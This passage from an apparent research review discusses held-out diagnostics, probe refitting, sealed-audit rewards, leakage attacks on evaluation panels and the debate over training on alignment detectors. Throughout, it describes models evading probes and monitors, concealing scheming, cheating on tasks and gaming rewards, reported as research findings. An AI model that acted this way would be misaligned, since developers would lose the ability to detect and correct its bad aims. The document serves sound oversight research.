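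It can also be hard to know what a diagnostic depends on. In Aether's runs, training on one of two diagnostics, a linear probe and a language-model monitor, harmed the other, although the two seem very different. Developers can test for shared weaknesses by making edits whose value they already know, as He and colleagues did for automated research loops. The score on an independent test should respond to genuine improvements and hardly change when an edit only helps the training score. This method finds only the weaknesses that somebody thought to build into an edit.

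### Refitting a diagnostic after training

If training has changed how a model represents a property, developers can fit a new probe to the trained model's activations. This worked well after Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned with a toxicity penalty.

Refitting the probe requires fresh labels from a method that training has not compromised. If the labels come from a judge that misses certain bad responses, the new probe will miss them too. The old and new probes are also different instruments, so a lower average reading from the new one doesn't show that the model improved. Refitting also can't help if the model's activations no longer contain the information in a form the probe can use.

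The risk is greater if developers refit the probe repeatedly and keep training against it. In each round, the representation may stay where it was, move to where a new probe can still find it, or move to where probes can't find it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that after a harmless move, another round carries much the same risk as the first. The reply was that repeated rounds put optimisation pressure on whether the property is readable at all.

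Repetition is dangerous even if the first participant is right. If each round has a 5% chance of moving the property out of the diagnostic's reach, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 rounds is 64%.

Taking activations from a frozen model avoids this danger, because training can't change how that model represents a given text. Wolf and colleagues collected exercises that their probe had wrongly rated as useful and trained another probe on them to correct the reward. In a small test, the corrected reward kept most of the gain without the concentration on one topic.

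### Limiting how often anyone sees a held-out result

Each time developers look at a held-out result, they can adapt to it. The reusable holdout limits how much they can learn from each result. A simpler rule is to fix a small number of looks before the run starts.

Checking a held-out diagnostic less often means finding problems later. In Aether's runs, diagnostics usually lost separation gradually, so a few checks during training could have revealed the problem before the end. Aether points out that such checks can easily turn into optimising the held-out diagnostic. The checks also need labelled responses, because a falling suspicion score is ambiguous by itself.

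### Rewarding progress on a sealed audit

A more ambitious proposal uses a hidden test as the reward and limits how misleading the total reward can become. In the scheme of Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, a learner earns reward when its predictions improve on a fixed set of examples. The learner can't inspect, choose or alter these examples. If E(θ) is the average loss on them, the reward at step t is

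r_t = E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t)

The reward is negative when the loss rises, and this sign matters. Suppose the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.7, back up to 1.9 and then down to 1.6. The rewards are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.4, exactly the overall improvement. The intermediate values always cancel:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = E(θ₀) − E(θ_T)

If developers replace negative rewards with zero, the total in this example becomes 0.6. A learner could then collect unlimited reward by repeatedly forgetting something and relearning it. In a test of such cycles, rewards under this version added up to 1.42, although the learner ended slightly worse than it began.

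The cancellation also requires a fixed set of examples. When Mittal and Gupta measured progress on the data the learner was currently training on, the total was about 29 to 30, while real progress on the hidden examples was about 0.7.

### The error budget for a finite panel

In practice, the hidden set contains only n examples, so its average loss differs from the true loss on all examples of that kind. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any model that training could reach. The measured starting and final losses can each be wrong by at most Δ, so the total reward exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ, regardless of the number of training steps. Mittal and Gupta have a computer-checked proof of this result.

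Mittal and Gupta bound Δ with the formula that gave the margin of error for k models tested on one validation set. They replace k with N, the number of possible models, and multiply the result by R, the largest possible loss, which they cap at about 4.6. With 1,000 possible models, 512 examples and 95% confidence, the error budget 2Δ is 0.94, which is more than the real progress of about 0.7 in the test above. Reducing the budget to 0.1 would take about 45,000 examples.

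N has to count every model that training could reach, not just the ones it visits. For a network with a million 16-bit parameters, even a Δ of a tenth of R would require more than 500 million examples. The result holds for networks of any size, but for large ones it requires too many examples to be useful unless someone can show that training can reach only a limited set of models.

A network with enough capacity can also memorise the panel. In one test, Mittal and Gupta trained directly on 24 panel examples. Apparent progress was +2.39, but loss on fresh examples got worse by 1.50.

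### A separate scheduler

Mittal and Gupta keep the reward separate from the scheduler, which decides what the learner trains on next. Their scheduler, EXP3, gives each source of training data a weight w and usually chooses sources with higher weights. After training on a source, it updates that source's weight:

w ← w × exp(ηr/p)

Here r is the audit reward, η sets the speed of adjustment and p is the probability with which the scheduler chose the source. Dividing by p compensates for the scheduler choosing some sources rarely. The scheduler can't correct a bad reward, so if a source earns high rewards without improving the model, the scheduler will choose it more often.

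The panel is "sealed" in the sense that its examples never enter the training data. But its readings still determine which data the model trains on, so it is a control signal rather than a held-out diagnostic. Developers would need another test set to check the final model independently.

In the main experiment, the learner could practise on 24 families of grid puzzles or on 8 sources of pure noise. Pure noise is a trap for methods that reward surprise, because it never becomes predictable. Under the audit reward it soon stops earning anything, because the loss on it can't fall below a fixed minimum. Mittal and Gupta used the same scheduler with several rewards and also tested fixed ways of choosing data. The averages over 20 seeds were:

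| Basis for choosing data | Accuracy on the grids | Training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the sealed audit | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| All sources equally | 37.6% | 25.0% |
| Novelty (RND) | 37.1% | 25.1% |
| Curiosity based on learned features (ICM) | 34.7% | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 33.8% | 50.4% |
| Puzzles only | 39.1% | 0% |

The audit reward clearly avoided the problem that the prediction-error reward had, but its accuracy was only 1.1 points higher than that of choosing all sources equally. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that this lead is narrow and regard the small share of time spent on noise as the more robust advantage, though ICM spent even less time on noise. The comparison also favored the audit reward, because the accuracy test used an audit panel too.

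### Tests of leakage

Mittal and Gupta tested how much information the panel leaks by building an attacker that saw only the released scores and repeatedly adjusted a model in response. With 200 panel examples and 8,000 queries, apparent progress exceeded progress on fresh examples by 3.24, about twice the calculated error budget of 1.64. The attack succeeded in all 20 seeds.

This is consistent with the theorem. The formula gives a budget of 1.64 for 8,000 models at 95% confidence, but an attacker who adapts to earlier scores could reach far more than 8,000 different models. Under the theorem, adaptation requires no larger budget only if the budget already covers every model the attacker could reach.

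Four ways of releasing less information kept the excess below 1.64:

- **A fresh subsample** for each score reduced it to 1.37.
- **The ladder**, which releases a new score only for a sufficient improvement, reduced it to zero.
- **Rounding** the scores reduced it to zero.
- **A single release** also reduced it to zero.

An excess of 1.37 counts as a successful defence by this standard, but it is about twice the real progress in the earlier test. A larger panel also helped. With full scores, the attack succeeded in every seed when the panel had up to 800 examples and in none when it had 3,200 or more.

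These defences don't address whether the panel measures the right thing. If the developers care about honesty but the panel contains grid puzzles, the reward can be irrelevant to honesty even when the accounting is perfect. Mittal and Gupta state this limit themselves.

### Fixing in advance what a bad reading will trigger

A held-out diagnostic is little use if developers can explain away any result they dislike. They can prevent this by writing down, before the run, what they will measure and what they will do for each outcome. For example, they might discard the model if a probe's AUROC on 200 labelled responses falls below 0.9, and count the test as invalid if fewer than 20 of the responses are bad.

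*AskALCF* (2026), which describes an AI support system for supercomputer users, applies this separation to changes in software and prompts. Before the team tests a change and accepts or rejects it, a reviewer names parts of past conversations that should improve and others that should stay the same. The team also keeps a separate set of 52 conversation turns out of design decisions, and no conversation has turns in both the training and evaluation sets.

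A rule also needs an outcome for a failed measurement. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the outcome "measurement invalid" when its method of measuring internal representations fails a preset check, so that a faulty measurement can't count as evidence that an effect is absent. In one of its pilot experiments, 28 of 30 runs showed the predicted effect, which narrowly missed the statistical criterion. The paper still reports that pilot as a failure, even though a later experiment succeeded on fresh seeds.

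Fixed rules can reject a result that narrowly misses the threshold. In *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent*, one experiment needed an improvement of 0.10 to succeed and reached 0.0966. The difference is almost certainly within the noise, but a threshold that can be changed after the result is known gives no protection. Fixed rules will also sometimes discard a good model, which is expensive after a large run.

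The rule has to specify the number of retries. If every run produces a bad model and each model has a 10% chance of passing the test, developers who allow themselves five attempts will accept a bad model 41% of the time.

### The dispute over training on alignment proxies

These practices matter most for tests of alignment, where a model that hides bad aims could pass every test that developers trained it on. Researchers disagree about how many of these tests to use in training. Some want developers to keep at least one measure, and anything similar to it, out of training entirely. Others think that training on strong and varied measures may produce better models, even if some of those measures become less useful as checks.

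People who want a strict holdout concede that good behaviour in training is already a proxy for good behaviour when the stakes are high, and many of their opponents would also keep some detectors out of training. The two sides still disagree about what to do when a useful training signal is also one of the few checks left.

The best argument for the strict holdout is that developers need it to find out whether any other method worked. If a detector of bad intentions stops flagging a model after training against it, the model may have good intentions or may have learned to conceal bad ones. One participant in the LessWrong discussion added that training on internal activations may leave nothing earlier in the causal chain to check. A developer who trains only on behaviour can still check the reasoning behind it, and one who also trains on reasoning can still check the activations.

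Advocates of a strict holdout also worry that incentives may lead companies to train on the chain of thought to fix ordinary product problems, such as careless work, and so lose evidence that would have exposed a model scheming against its developers. One of them expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it teaches concealment, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

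Opponents of the strict view reply that a model may not learn good reasoning for high-stakes situations if training never rewards it. A strong detector can make honesty easier to learn than evasion, and several different detectors can cover one another's gaps. Aether's stronger monitor, which the model rarely evaded, is some evidence for this. The model's internals may also contain more evidence than the strict view assumes, so if linear probes stop working, other ways of interpreting activations might still work.

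When a detector flags a response, developers can also use more targeted fixes than a penalty. They can repair the task that made cheating possible, leave the response out of training, or have a model state the principle that the response violated and then train on examples of reasoning from that principle. These fixes reduce the pressure to evade the detector because they don't directly reward the model for a low reading. Some pressure remains because they still select what the model learns from.

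Anwar and colleagues offer the best experimental case for training on a property of the reasoning itself. They reward a close connection between a model's reasoning z and its answer o to a prompt x:

I = log π(o|z, x) − log [average over k of π(o|z_k, x)]

The average covers 16 different chains of thought for the same prompt. If an answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% on average, I equals ln 4, or about 1.39, before adjusting for length. The reward doesn't require labels for cheating.

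When they added this reward to runs that were also training against the monitor, the monitor's accuracy stayed high. Cheating disappeared during training on the coding task, never became common on the maths task, and fell but remained on the Lean task. For coding and maths, the cheating rates are better evidence than the monitor's accuracy, because they came from hidden tests or known answers, while the monitor was part of the reward.

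The same experiment also shows that a second measure of the reasoning can be misleading when used as a check. A separate language model rated how completely the reasoning explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. On the maths task, training against the monitor raised this rating from 2.1 to 3.3, even though it made the monitor less accurate and the reasoning a worse guide to what the model did.

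Anwar and colleagues also tried to get a 120-billion-parameter model to game the new reward by explaining the reward to it. Deliberate attempts stayed at around 1% of responses, but the share of chains of thought that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 26% with one explanation and to 55% with another. They conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward successfully, which seems fair for the 500 steps they tested.

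Researchers could test the dispute directly by starting with models that have known hidden faults and several methods for detecting them. They would train against one method, then measure how much rarer the bad behaviour became and how well the other methods detected what was left. They could repeat this with several methods in the reward and with targeted responses instead of penalties, and include a control run.

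The important result would be the rate of undetected bad behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of responses and a held-out detector misses 10% of these cases, so 2% of all responses are bad and undetected. If a penalty cuts misbehaviour to 5% but makes the detector miss 60% of the remaining cases, the undetected share rises to 3%. If a targeted method cuts misbehaviour only to 8% and the detector misses 15% of those cases, the undetected share falls to 1.2%. The strict side would expect this share to rise as more detectors enter training, while the other side would expect it to fall if the detectors are strong and different enough. However, the experiment needs faults that researchers planted, and a model might use different methods to conceal aims it developed on its own.
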